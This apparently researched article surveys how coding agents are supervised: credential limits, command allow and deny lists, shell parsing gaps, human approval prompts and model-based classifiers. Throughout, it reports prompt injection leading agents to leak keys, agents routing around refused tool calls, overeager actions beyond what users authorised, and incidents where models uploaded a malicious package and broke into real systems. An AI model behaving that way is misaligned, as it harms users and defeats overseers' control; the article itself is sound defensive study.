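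The developer could have the agent fix the failing test in a session without credentials. The developer would then review the changes and push them, either personally or from a new session. Most of the stranger's text would stay in the first session, but the edited code would leave it, so this arrangement is only as safe as the developer's review.

The other common reply is to restrict the outward channel first. Willison calls it "by far the easiest leg to restrict" without making a system much less useful, and OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT takes this approach. Vendors had already been doing this case by case. By mid-2025, Willison had seen this kind of theft reported in more than a dozen products, and vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the route the data had taken. The approach suits coding fairly well, since the agent can read, edit and test without a network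 once the packages are installed. But letting the agent push its own commits reopens a channel, and blocking outgoing traffic doesn't prevent deletion or a backdoor in the code.

When the outward channel has to stay open, developers can limit the harm from a leak by giving the agent less valuable secrets. After the Antigravity demonstration, Willison advised developers to give coding agents only credentials for non-production accounts with strict spending limits. A thief could then run up a limited bill but couldn't reach customers' data.

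The agent can still fix the failing test with the key removed and the network off. Investigating a fault in a live service is harder to restrict this way, because the agent needs a working credential, logs that contain text written by strangers, and a connection to the cloud provider. Meta's rule requires supervision for that job.

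## Why checking a command's text does not settle what it does

Checking commands against a list takes less effort than any other kind of supervision, because it doesn't involve a person or another model. The harness compares each command with stored patterns, runs those listed as safe and stops those listed as dangerous. OpenAI says its rules for Codex let common harmless commands run without approval, and can block specific dangerous ones or require approval for them. But the harness compares only the text of a command, while the developer cares about what the command will do.

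### Allow lists and deny lists

An allow list names the commands that may run without a permission prompt. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Sema Code*, a framework for building coding agents, write out a simple version of the test. Let head(c) be the first word of a command c, and let W be the set of permitted words. A line that joins several commands c₁ to cₚ passes if and only if

head(cᵢ) ∈ W for every i from 1 to p.

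If any part of a command line fails the check, the whole line needs approval. Claude Code's patterns can include more than the first word, so a rule can allow `git log`, which shows a project's history, without allowing other Git commands. This distinction matters because Git can list, delete or publish a branch, depending on the words after `git`.

A deny list blocks the commands it lists, and other rules cover the rest. When rules conflict, the stricter one generally wins. For example, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then rules that prompt the user, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches.

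In their 1975 paper, Saltzer and Schroeder preferred listing what is permitted to listing what is forbidden. A harmless command left off an allow list triggers an unnecessary prompt, which the user notices, but a harmful command left off a deny list runs, perhaps without anyone noticing.

An allow list loses this advantage when its entries are too broad, which can easily happen during ordinary work. GitHub warns that if Copilot asks to delete one file and the user approves the command for the rest of the session, the approval covers every use of that command, including one that empties the folder.

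### The shell rewrites the text

Before starting a program, the shell splits the command line into words, then replaces variables with their values and wildcard patterns with the names of matching files. If a developer types `ls *.txt` in a folder with two text files, the listing program `ls` receives two file names and no asterisk. In another folder, the same line produces a different list. A text filter inspects the line before these steps, but the program acts on the result.

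In all eight production coding agents that Li (2026) examined in *ParseGap*, a checker parses the command with its own parser and decides whether to approve it. The harness then passes the original text to a shell, which parses it again. The approval is reliable only if the two readings agree, but shell grammars are large and differ from one shell to another. According to *Manage approvals and permissions* in Microsoft's VS Code documentation, the editor parses commands for two other shells with a grammar written for Bash.

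Even if the checker and the shell parse a command the same way, the program it starts still interprets its own arguments. Many tools can either just read files or change them, depending on the options used, so the checker also needs to know what each tool's options do.

In Li's tests, each of the eight checkers approved some commands whose effects broke the policy it was supposed to enforce. A mid-2026 survey by Adversa AI found that attackers could evade the guards in 10 of 11 open-source agents, according to SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026).

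### Allowing one program can allow them all

An interpreter such as Python runs whatever program it receives. A rule that allows any command beginning with `python` therefore allows any action a Python program can take, including deleting files, opening network connections and starting other programs. Adding a rule that denies a particular delete command does little to prevent deletion, because a Python program can delete files without using that command.

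Such rules are common. In Anthropic's figures for June 2026, 5% of users allowed any command and another 43% had interpreter rules with the same effect. Anthropic doesn't specify whether these are shares of all active command-line users or only of the 49.5% who had written an allow rule for the shell. In effect, either 48% of active users had allowed every command, which is nearly everyone who had written a rule, or about a quarter had.

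Auto mode ignores rules this broad because they would let commands skip the classifier. The rules apply again when the user switches to another mode.

Build tools and test runners raise the same problem less visibly. In a JavaScript project, `npm test` runs the command listed under "test" in the project's configuration file, which usually starts a test runner that loads and executes the test files. A rule allowing `npm test` therefore lets the agent run code from files it may be allowed to edit, just as a rule allowing Python does, even though it looks much narrower. An agent that can both edit and run the tests can run any program it can write.

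Some development tools run another command, the inner command, in a prepared environment. Anthropic's documentation warns that a rule for such a tool covers every command passed to it, and recommends naming the inner command in the rule as well. This helps if the inner command has a fixed function, but not if it is a test runner.

### The same text with different effects

Suppose the developer asks the agent to fix the failing test, and the agent's first command is `npm test`. Claude Code's permission prompt includes an option to stop asking about commands that begin with `npm test`. If the developer chooses it, Claude Code also stops asking about them in later sessions in the same repository.

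In the first run, the test adds up the prices of three items and reports that the total doesn't match the expected one. It changes nothing on the disk. The agent then corrects the code and, to make later faults easier to trace, adds a line to the test file that saves the calculated total in `results.txt`. When the agent runs `npm test` again, the test passes and creates that file in the project.

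The command's text was identical both times. Li's notation helps show why a text filter fails here. Let Eff(s, σ) be the effects of running the text s in the state σ, which covers the project's files, the files outside it and the environment variables. A filter computes its decision D(s) from the text alone. Only σ changed between the two runs, so the effects changed but the decision had to stay the same. Under a policy that forbids any change to the disk, the filter would have to be wrong about one of the runs. A better parser wouldn't help, because the missing information was in the test file.

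Saving a total is harmless, but the same rule would have allowed any other line in the test file to run. It would also allow the attacker's file to run if the tests load it, even though the developer approved the command before anyone had looked at that file.

A command's effect may depend on state that is not on the laptop. Anthropic notes that the same `git push` can be routine or a leak, depending on whether the code goes to the team's private repository or a public one. Auto mode therefore gathers two facts that the command's text often omits. It looks up whether the destination is public, private or trusted before the push runs, and it gives the classifier the repository's current status before a command that could discard uncommitted work.

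Fetching a public web address is usually acceptable, but not if the address contains confidential data. Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026) give this example in *FLOWSH*. They conclude that "even syntactically simple commands need not have predictable effects", and propose tracking a command's effects while it runs.

A command's effect can also change between the check and the run. An install command that doesn't pin a version may fetch different code from one day to the next. When one of its own file tools opens an approved file, Claude Code confirms that the path still leads to the place it checked. This works because the tool call names the file, whereas a command that runs a test suite may open thousands of files it doesn't name.

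### What Rice's theorem rules out

A more thorough checker could read the test file, and everything the tests load, and work out what they would do. Rice's theorem, published by the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice in 1953, limits how well this kind of program analysis can work. It states that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless the property is trivial, meaning that either all programs have it or none do.

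"Deletes a file outside the project" isn't trivial, since some programs do this and others don't. The theorem concerns what a program computes, so applying it here means counting changes to files as part of the program's output. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose a perfect checker for this property exists.
2. Take any program P. Write a new program Q that first runs P with no access to real files and then, if P ever finishes, deletes a file outside the project.
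3. Q deletes the file if P finishes, and deletes nothing if P runs forever.
4. The checker's verdict on Q would therefore reveal whether P finishes.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program, what it will do, so a perfect checker cannot exist. The result applies to shell commands because a command can start any program, and the shell's own language can express any computation.

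The theorem rules out a checker that handles every possible command, always gives an answer and is always right. A checker can still be right about many commands and refuse the rest. At the extreme, a checker that refuses everything never lets a harmful command through. Ordinary commands can also still be easy to analyse. For example, `pwd` prints the name of the current folder.

The theorem assumes unlimited time and memory. If the harness stops every command after ten minutes, a checker could in principle find out what a command does by running it for ten minutes on an exact copy of everything the command can reach. For a command that uses the network, that copy would have to include other people's servers.

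A practical checker therefore has to make mistakes. Its designers can accept that it will allow some harmful commands and block some harmless ones, or they can try to ensure that its only mistakes are blocking harmless commands.

### Checkers that accept some errors

Most command lists let some harmful commands through, and vendors admit it. Microsoft calls automatic approval of terminal commands in VS Code "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary". Anthropic says in its documentation that a deny rule covers the form of a command that Claude usually produces, and "isn't a security boundary around the program".

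A deny rule of this kind still helps against mistakes. An overeager agent that decides to publish its work will probably write the push command in the usual way, and the rule will block it. The rule protects much less if the agent keeps looking for another way to finish the task, as Gemini did in the Antigravity demonstration when a tool refused to read the credentials file.

Scoring commands can catch more than a fixed list. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, describe a checker that rewrites each command into a standard form and rates it on four signals: the kind of action, the paths it names, its resemblance to known dangerous patterns, and its structure. The total is a weighted sum:

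score = w₁ × action + w₂ × paths + w₃ × patterns + w₄ × structure

CARE allows commands with low scores and blocks those with high scores. For scores in between, it blocks the command if one signal is strong enough and otherwise leaves the decision to a language model. On the main test set, CARE wrongly flagged 0.91% of harmless commands and took 2.32 milliseconds on average. Its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of harmful commands caught, was 85.64%. If half the commands in this balanced test set were harmful, the F1 score and the false alarm rate imply that CARE caught about 76% of the harmful ones.

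That is a good result for a filter that rarely interrupts anyone, but it still misses about one harmful command in four. CARE also assesses each command separately, without using the user's request or the earlier conversation. The paper describes the goal of the rewriting step as "bounded normalization, not full semantic recovery", and it presents CARE as an addition to a sandbox, not a replacement for one.

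### Refusing whatever the checker cannot resolve

The best defense of text checks is that a checker can parse each command fully and refuse any whose meaning it can't determine. Existing products do this in part. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, a page of the Codex documentation, Codex splits a line into separate commands only if it consists of plain words joined by a few simple operators. If the line contains variables, wildcards or other advanced features, Codex doesn't interpret them and applies its rules to the whole line as one call to the shell. Claude Code asks for approval when it can't fully parse a command, and always asks about commands longer than 10,000 characters.

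Careful parsing matters in Codex because an allow rule lets a command run outside the sandbox. A rule that is too broad therefore removes a limit that the operating system would otherwise enforce.

Li built a stricter checker called ShellPlan. It accepts only a limited part of Bash and translates each command once into a structured plan. It then compares every program in the plan with a specification of the options and arguments that program may have. The specifications cover 20 common utilities, most of them for inspecting files. ShellPlan repeats the check after filling in variables and wildcards, then starts the approved programs directly. It never passes the command's text to a shell, which could interpret it differently from the checker. Someone must approve anything outside the specifications.

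Li proves that ShellPlan runs only what it has authorised. For the specified utilities, Li also proves limits on which programs can start and which files they can write. The second proof assumes that these utilities behave as specified and that the programs and settings outside the project are trustworthy. It doesn't cover reading, so an approved command could still print the file with the cloud key.

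In tests, ShellPlan admitted none of 4,174 harmful commands. In a benchmark with ten models, none of 90 attack runs succeeded with ShellPlan, compared with 62 without a checker. Li designed both the checker and much of the testing. Such software is difficult to get right. Two rounds of close review found 14 separate security flaws in earlier versions, and the final version still has one known gap in a mode that allows writing.

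ShellPlan's drawback is that it blocks some legitimate work. Li replayed commands that agents had run while fixing real bugs and counted how many of the read-only ones ShellPlan would allow.

| Test | Without a checker | With ShellPlan |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless tasks completed, all ten models | 93 of 100 | 74 of 100 |
| Harmless tasks completed, six frontier models | 60 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| Harmless tasks completed, four smaller models | 33 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
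| Read-only commands admitted, first set of recorded sessions | – | 343 of 456 |
| Read-only commands admitted, second set of recorded sessions | – | 0 of 108 |

In the second set of sessions, the agent began every command by changing to the project's folder, which ShellPlan doesn't support. That step and one unlisted utility accounted for about 90% of the refusals across both sets, and Li considers both fixable. The task results also somewhat overstate how much ShellPlan would hinder ordinary work, because four of every ten tasks deliberately asked for shell features that it rejects. Nobody was available to approve refused commands in that benchmark, so the agent had to find another way or give up, and the frontier models usually found another way. In everyday use, the refusals would go to the developer as permission prompts, and their value would depend on how carefully the developer read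 them.

Test runners are a harder problem, because no specification of a test runner's options can cover what the tests do. When Li added the Python test runner pytest to the permitted programs, 44 of the 398 commands that ShellPlan admitted had effects that the read-only policy forbade, and all 44 were test runs. Those effects may have been as harmless as saving a cache file, but ShellPlan could not determine that in advance. The agent has to run the failing test to fix it, so ShellPlan can only ask the developer for approval every time or let the project's code run unrestricted.

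## Asking a person to approve each command

When a text check can't establish what a command will do, as with a test runner, the harness can show the command to the developer and wait for an answer. This leaves the decision to the person who knows what the task is for. It works only if that person reads the prompt, understands what the command will do, knows enough about the task and the agent's earlier steps to judge it, and can refuse without much trouble. If any of these conditions is missing, the harness still receives an approval, but nobody has really checked the command.

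### Approval rates

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. In August, it put the figure at 97%. It suspects approval fatigue, in which people who face many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users rejected larger decisions far more often, including 39% of Claude's plans.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that a user is inattentive. Most commands in ordinary development are harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would approve most of them. If 3% of commands deserved refusal, that reviewer would approve 97%, while someone who approves every command without reading it would approve 100%. To tell these users apart, researchers need to know how many of the harmful commands each one refuses.

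Many developers turn off the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off, and Anthropic reported that 62% of users had either used that mode at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. The newsletter Resilient Cyber describes an earlier Anthropic study in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users who had reached 750 sessions.

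The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%. Resilient Cyber sees this as a deliberate change from checking each action to watching the agent and stepping in. A user who is watching can catch an agent that is slowly going wrong, but a command that sends out the cloud key may finish before they can react.

### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic's August article also describes an experiment that measured refusals directly. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the organisers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the text changed,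 so approving the prompt did not run the dangerous command.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's approval classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

With this many testers, sampling error is only about two percentage points either way, so the main uncertainty is whether the result applies to everyday work. The testers had none of their own code, credentials or customers at stake, and could reasonably have assumed that little in a test environment mattered. A developer working on a live database might check commands more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. The command was also easier to recognise than the plausible missteps in Anthropic's incident log. Anthropic commissioned the study and used it to support making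 the classifier the default.

The drop from 17% to 5% is consistent with approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people at different points in a session. Testers who click quickly may also be more likely to reach 50 prompts. Fatigue can't explain most of the failures, since about five in six testers approved the command even early in a session.

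People did better in two experiments where reviewing was their only task. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), people using a conventional prompt refused 45% of unsafe requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven.

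Bad requests made up half of the total in one experiment and more than a third in the other. A developer using a coding agent is more like Anthropic's testers, busy with something else and expecting the next prompt to be harmless. Willison, who prefers limits that don't depend on a model's judgement, accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behaviour.

### Whether people read the prompts

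Security researchers knew about this problem long before coding agents existed. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2010 study in which people accepted consent dialogs out of habit when the dialogs looked like familiar boilerplate, and a 2012 study in which few users read or understood the permission screens shown when they installed an app. Research from 2013 found that a warning's design strongly affects how well it works, so inattention isn't inevitable.

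Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners how they handle agents' permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their diligence, so the true figures may be worse. In a much smaller sample, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) found that only 3 of 16 agent users read prompts carefully, while 13 clicked "Always Allow" to get rid of them.

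Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven kinds of agent action for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, and 64% said they often approved at least one kind without close review. The share for each kind ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

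Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more actions. The survey can't show what causes the gap, but it gives little reason to expect that warning developers would be enough.

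### Judging the command

Reading an approval prompt carefully helps only if it contains what the person needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents harming users' files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt showed a command without its effect on files. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but doesn't show what the script does.

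In other cases the command is clear, but the reason to refuse it is something the agent did earlier. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. It then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The user has allowed the tool and approved the recipient, and the file name is unremarkable, so nothing in the prompt suggests a problem. A coding agent could similarly copy the cloud key into a project file and later ask to push the project.

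Hossain and colleagues tested whether better approval prompts help. They recruited 80 volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four prompt designs. Every participant judged six unsafe and six harmless requests involving email, documents or purchasing.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
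| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the combined effect worked only slightly better than showing a plain log, and the difference could be due to chance. Even with the best design, participants approved nearly a quarter of unsafe requests, although they knew their job was to review requests. In the first of three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants also missed small but consequential errors in a detailed display of an agent's steps.

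The better prompts took more effort. Compared with the short description, the best design doubled the time per decision and raised the average workload score from 27.3 to 43.0. Anthropic says prompts can require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. At 100 a day, the best design would add about 28 minutes of reading. Prompts with enough information to support a good decision are therefore practical only if developers see few of them.

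### What a refusal costs

Approving a command takes one click, but after refusing one, the developer may have to explain what the agent should do instead or do that step by hand. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues questions the agent about deletions and prefers to carry out any justified ones personally, which is careful but gives up some of the time the agent was supposed to save. Another practitioner said that clicking something every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster".

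Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users reject a single action without rejecting the agent's whole approach, which would make refusals less disruptive. They didn't measure how much this would change people's decisions. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 papers and open-source systems that also examines commercial agents, finds that the commercial products tend to offer AI guardrails as the only alternative to constant permission requests.

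### Fewer and larger decisions

The best defence of human approval is that its problems come from products asking too often and about steps that are too small. A developer could instead approve a plan at the start, review the finished changes, and get individual prompts only for irreversible actions.

The 39% rejection rate shows that people don't treat plans as a formality. But a developer may reject a plan because they want a different design, so the rate doesn't measure how many dangerous steps they catch. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer more direct evidence in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, a study of four ways to supervise an agent on live websites, with 48 participants. Plan-based strategies were associated with fewer problematic actions by the agent, but they didn't improve people's ability to stop visible problematic actions to the same degree.

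Plan review should therefore help most with misunderstandings and overeager agents. It protects less against prompt injection, because the developer approves the plan before the agent opens the attacker's file. The plan may also list only "run the tests", which reveals no more than the command does.

The agent can instead pause for confirmation at a few points during the task. Zhou, Roy and colleagues developed a method for placing these checkpoints where they should save the most time (*When Should Users Check?*, 2025). Of 48 participants, 81% preferred it to confirming only at the end, and tasks took 13.54% less time. The study measured convenience and the repair of mistakes, so it doesn't show whether people would catch an attack.

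Reducing the number of prompts doesn't guarantee better decisions. In another part of Yan's study, participants wrote standing rules that told the assistant to allow, ask about or never take certain kinds of action. This cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the share of out-of-scope actions blocked fell to 39.6%. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked about an out-of-scope action, they approved it 66.8% of the time. People who saw a prompt for every action approved 40.3% of the same actions. The whole study took about 11 minutes, so fewer prompts had little chance to help by reducing fatigue. According to OpenAI, Codex's Auto-review stops for a person about 200 times less often than manual approval, but a model makes most of the decisions instead.

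### Reviewing finished changes

Developers already know how to review code, and a finished change gives them something concrete to examine. But some of the 17 experienced developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) treated passing tests as a guarantee that code they found hard to review was correct.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well programmers catch a coding agent's mistakes. They had 36 programmers use an agent to complete small Python tasks. In some tasks, the agent's code passed the supplied checks but violated a requirement or failed on an unusual input. Participants had been warned that the checks covered only basic functionality, yet they fixed just 28 of 71 such defects. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.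 They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. When a failed check revealed a defect, participants readily found it.

These were ordinary bugs in short functions. Real changes are often larger, and an attacker would try to make a backdoor look harmless. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the code agents produce.

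Reviewers may also become less attentive over time. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests on GitHub during 2025. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while the number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written changes in the same repositories declined over the period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, but they didn't measure code quality, so reviewers may have approved more and commented less because the agents' code improved.

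Even a careful review covers only the agent's code changes. If a command has already sent the cloud key to a stranger, the developer can read every changed line and find no sign of it.

### Keeping prompts for irreversible actions

Data deleted without a backup and leaked secrets are hard to recover, so a prompt before such actions is worth some delay. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely than others. But in Yan's study, 12 of the 34 people who saw a prompt for every action approved the permanent deletion of an old work timesheet, which their task hadn't called for. They might have been more likely to notice the deletion if it had been the only prompt that day, but none of these experiments tested prompts that appeared only before irreversible actions.

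The harness would also have to identify irreversible actions. Yan built a system that used a language model to sort an agent's tools by their consequences. In a simulation of rules forbidding whole categories of action, the system failed to block 14% of the tools in forbidden categories. Shell commands would be even harder to sort.

Some actions are easy to identify in advance, such as deploying to a live service. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. When it introduced auto mode in March, it wrote that switching to the classifier was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. A developer who deploys once a day has time to spend several minutes checking what will change and where, but can't do that for every command an agent runs while fixing a test.

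## Relying on a language model to judge what is safe

A language model can review every command an agent proposes, including the many that a developer has no time to read. It doesn't get tired, and unlike a list of patterns, it can compare a command with what the user asked for. Vendors train the working model, which writes the commands, to avoid harmful actions, and some also add a second model as an approval classifier.

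Either model can be responsible for a product's good results. If the working model attempts a harmful action with probability a, and the classifier lets such an action through with probability m, then

P(harm) = a × m

The coding agent's model has a task to finish and has read the attacker's file. The classifier only has to allow or block actions, and its designers can keep the file out of its input. The two models can therefore fail for different reasons, and a test of the whole product may not show which one prevented the harm.

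### The working model's own caution

Current models resist most planted instructions without any outside check, but they are less reliable when a legitimate request is ambiguous. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) describes a benchmark with 69 families of operations tasks, such as deleting stale branches, rolling back a release or revoking someone's access. Each family is based on a documented incident, vulnerability or tool behaviour. The requests are harmless but don't fully specify the target or the scope, and agents built on different models consistently went beyond what the user had authorised.

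*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 128 requests of this kind with the permission checks off. The model completed 38 of them (29.7%) safely.

A model may also misread evidence that should make it stop. In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic examined four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. Their prompts said they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

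In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, then used credentials leaked by one of the 15 systems that installed it. In its written reasoning, the model kept describing the environment as a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was real. Anthropic reran the model from points in the transcript with stronger evidence that the environment was real, and its actions hardly changed until that evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model were much more likely to recognise that the system was real when Anthropic showed them single outputs from the incident without the preceding context.

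Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It realised its target was a real company but assumed the exercise covered that company, because it shared a name with the fictional target and was reachable from the test network. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but now attributes them to recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is already doing.

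The tests ran without the usual safeguards and instructed the models to attack something, so they don't show how often a coding agent would behave like this. Newer models also tried to cross the boundary less often in simulated coding tasks that they couldn't finish without probing or breaking out of a sandbox. Mythos 5 tried in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Still, the experiment with single outputs supports adding a second model as a judge, because one that hasn't spent hours on the task may read the same evidence more accurately.

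### What auto mode's classifier receives

Claude Code's auto mode skips the classifier for file reads, most project edits and commands that match a narrow allow rule. If the developer in the example once told Claude Code to stop asking about `npm test`, the classifier normally doesn't check that command. Anthropic warns in its configuration guide that a narrow rule can let through a command with a destructive argument, and it offers a setting that sends almost every shell command to the classifier.

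For each action it reviews, the classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's earlier tool calls and the contents of CLAUDE.md, the file where a project keeps its instructions for the agent. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue the classifier into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user approved something earlier. It also leaves out the results of tool calls, because hostile text usually arrives in them. If the attacker's file leads the agent to send the cloud key to an outside address, the classifier can tell from the command and the user's request alone that the user never asked for this.

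Anthropic also tried giving the classifier other combinations of inputs. It did worse on overeager actions when the explanations and results were included, perhaps because a longer transcript is harder to read and gives the agent's framing more influence. It missed the fewest harmful actions when it saw only the tool calls, but it also blocked things the user had clearly asked for.

Anthropic documents this filtering for the review requests that Claude Code itself sends. In many current sessions, Anthropic's servers review actions as part of the session's ordinary model requests.

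### How the classifier decides

A fast filter first outputs a single yes-or-no token, under instructions to block when in doubt. Most actions pass and run immediately. If the filter blocks an action, the model processes the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding. When Anthropic introduced auto mode in March, it published error rates for the filter alone and for the full process.

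| | Harmless actions blocked, in 10,000 real tool calls | Harmful actions missed, in 52 real overeager actions | Harmful actions missed, in 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and second reading | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second reading prevents about 810 wrongful blocks in every 10,000 harmless calls, but it more than doubles the share of overeager actions that run. The 17% therefore depends partly on a choice about how much interruption users will tolerate. Willison noted that at launch the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 even if another model did the coding. The default is now Sonnet 5, so these rates may no longer hold.

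The classifier's instructions tell it to judge an action's real effect. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier should assess the script, which it can find in an earlier tool call. This is an advantage over a text filter that examines each command separately, but it doesn't extend to code the agent didn't write, because the classifier may never receive it.

The instructions also define consent strictly, so "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a whole batch of them. Users can override some rules by naming the exact action. For example, a user who wants a force push, which overwrites a branch's history, has to ask for it and identify the branch. Other rules, which by default include the ban on sending sensitive data out, apply whatever the user says. But all of the rules are prose that a model interprets, so even an absolute rule works only if the classifier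 recognises the action.

When the classifier refuses an action, the agent receives a reason and can look for a safer way to continue. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. If the classifier fails to return a verdict, the action doesn't run.

A separate scan on Anthropic's servers checks each file, web page or command output for attempts to redirect the agent before the text enters the context. If the scan finds one, it adds a warning but leaves the text in place. An attack therefore succeeds only if the planted instruction misleads the working model, either undetected or despite the warning, and the classifier accepts the resulting action without having seen the planted text. Anthropic argues that getting past both layers is significantly harder than getting past either alone.

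When an agent delegates work to another agent, the classifier checks the assignment first. The check has to come then because the second agent receives the assignment as if it were the user's own request. The classifier also reviews the finished work, but can then only attach a warning.

### Evidence that auto mode prevents harm

In the August study of 1,053 professional testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the dangerous commands, or 89%, while the testers refused 13.6%. Auto mode's block rate stayed flat as sessions got longer. When Anthropic compared the decisions command by command, auto mode had blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers had refused only six that auto mode allowed. Another 110 got past both. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, so adding reviewers as inattentive as these would have helped very little.

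Anthropic, which commissioned the study, didn't report how many different commands the testers saw. A classifier will usually give the same answer to the same command, so if the organisers reused a few dozen commands, the 89% is less precise than it would be with 1,053 different ones. Judging by the published error rates, the classifier also seems to make more mistakes on actions that resemble what the user wanted.

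Anthropic studied sessions from real work that its safety systems had flagged for review in May and June 2026, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

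This result is encouraging and, unlike the tester study, comes from real projects, but it doesn't establish that the classifier caused the difference. Auto mode was still optional at the time, so the people who chose it may have differed from other users in their habits or in the work they gave the agent. The safety systems may also have flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, which would lower the share of flagged sessions that involved serious harm even if auto mode prevented nothing.

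Anthropic has also described individual cases. In one, an upload to an internal drive failed, so Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and auto mode blocked the attempt. In another, a user asked for read-only access to billing, but Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, and auto mode detected the mismatch. Either case would have been hard to catch with a fixed list, because both actions are legitimate when someone has asked for them.

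Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code and Codex, in the versions available on July 17, 2026, against prompt injection. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and Anthropic had no access to the scenarios. They counted an attack as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm outside a test, such as data theft or financial fraud. In Claude Code's auto mode, all 720 attempts failed against each of Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review, 5.83% succeeded.

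The testers had developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, not against any of the models they compared. They also supplied their own browser tools, which lacked the protections in either vendor's browser extension. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, so the figure for Codex may already have been out of date.

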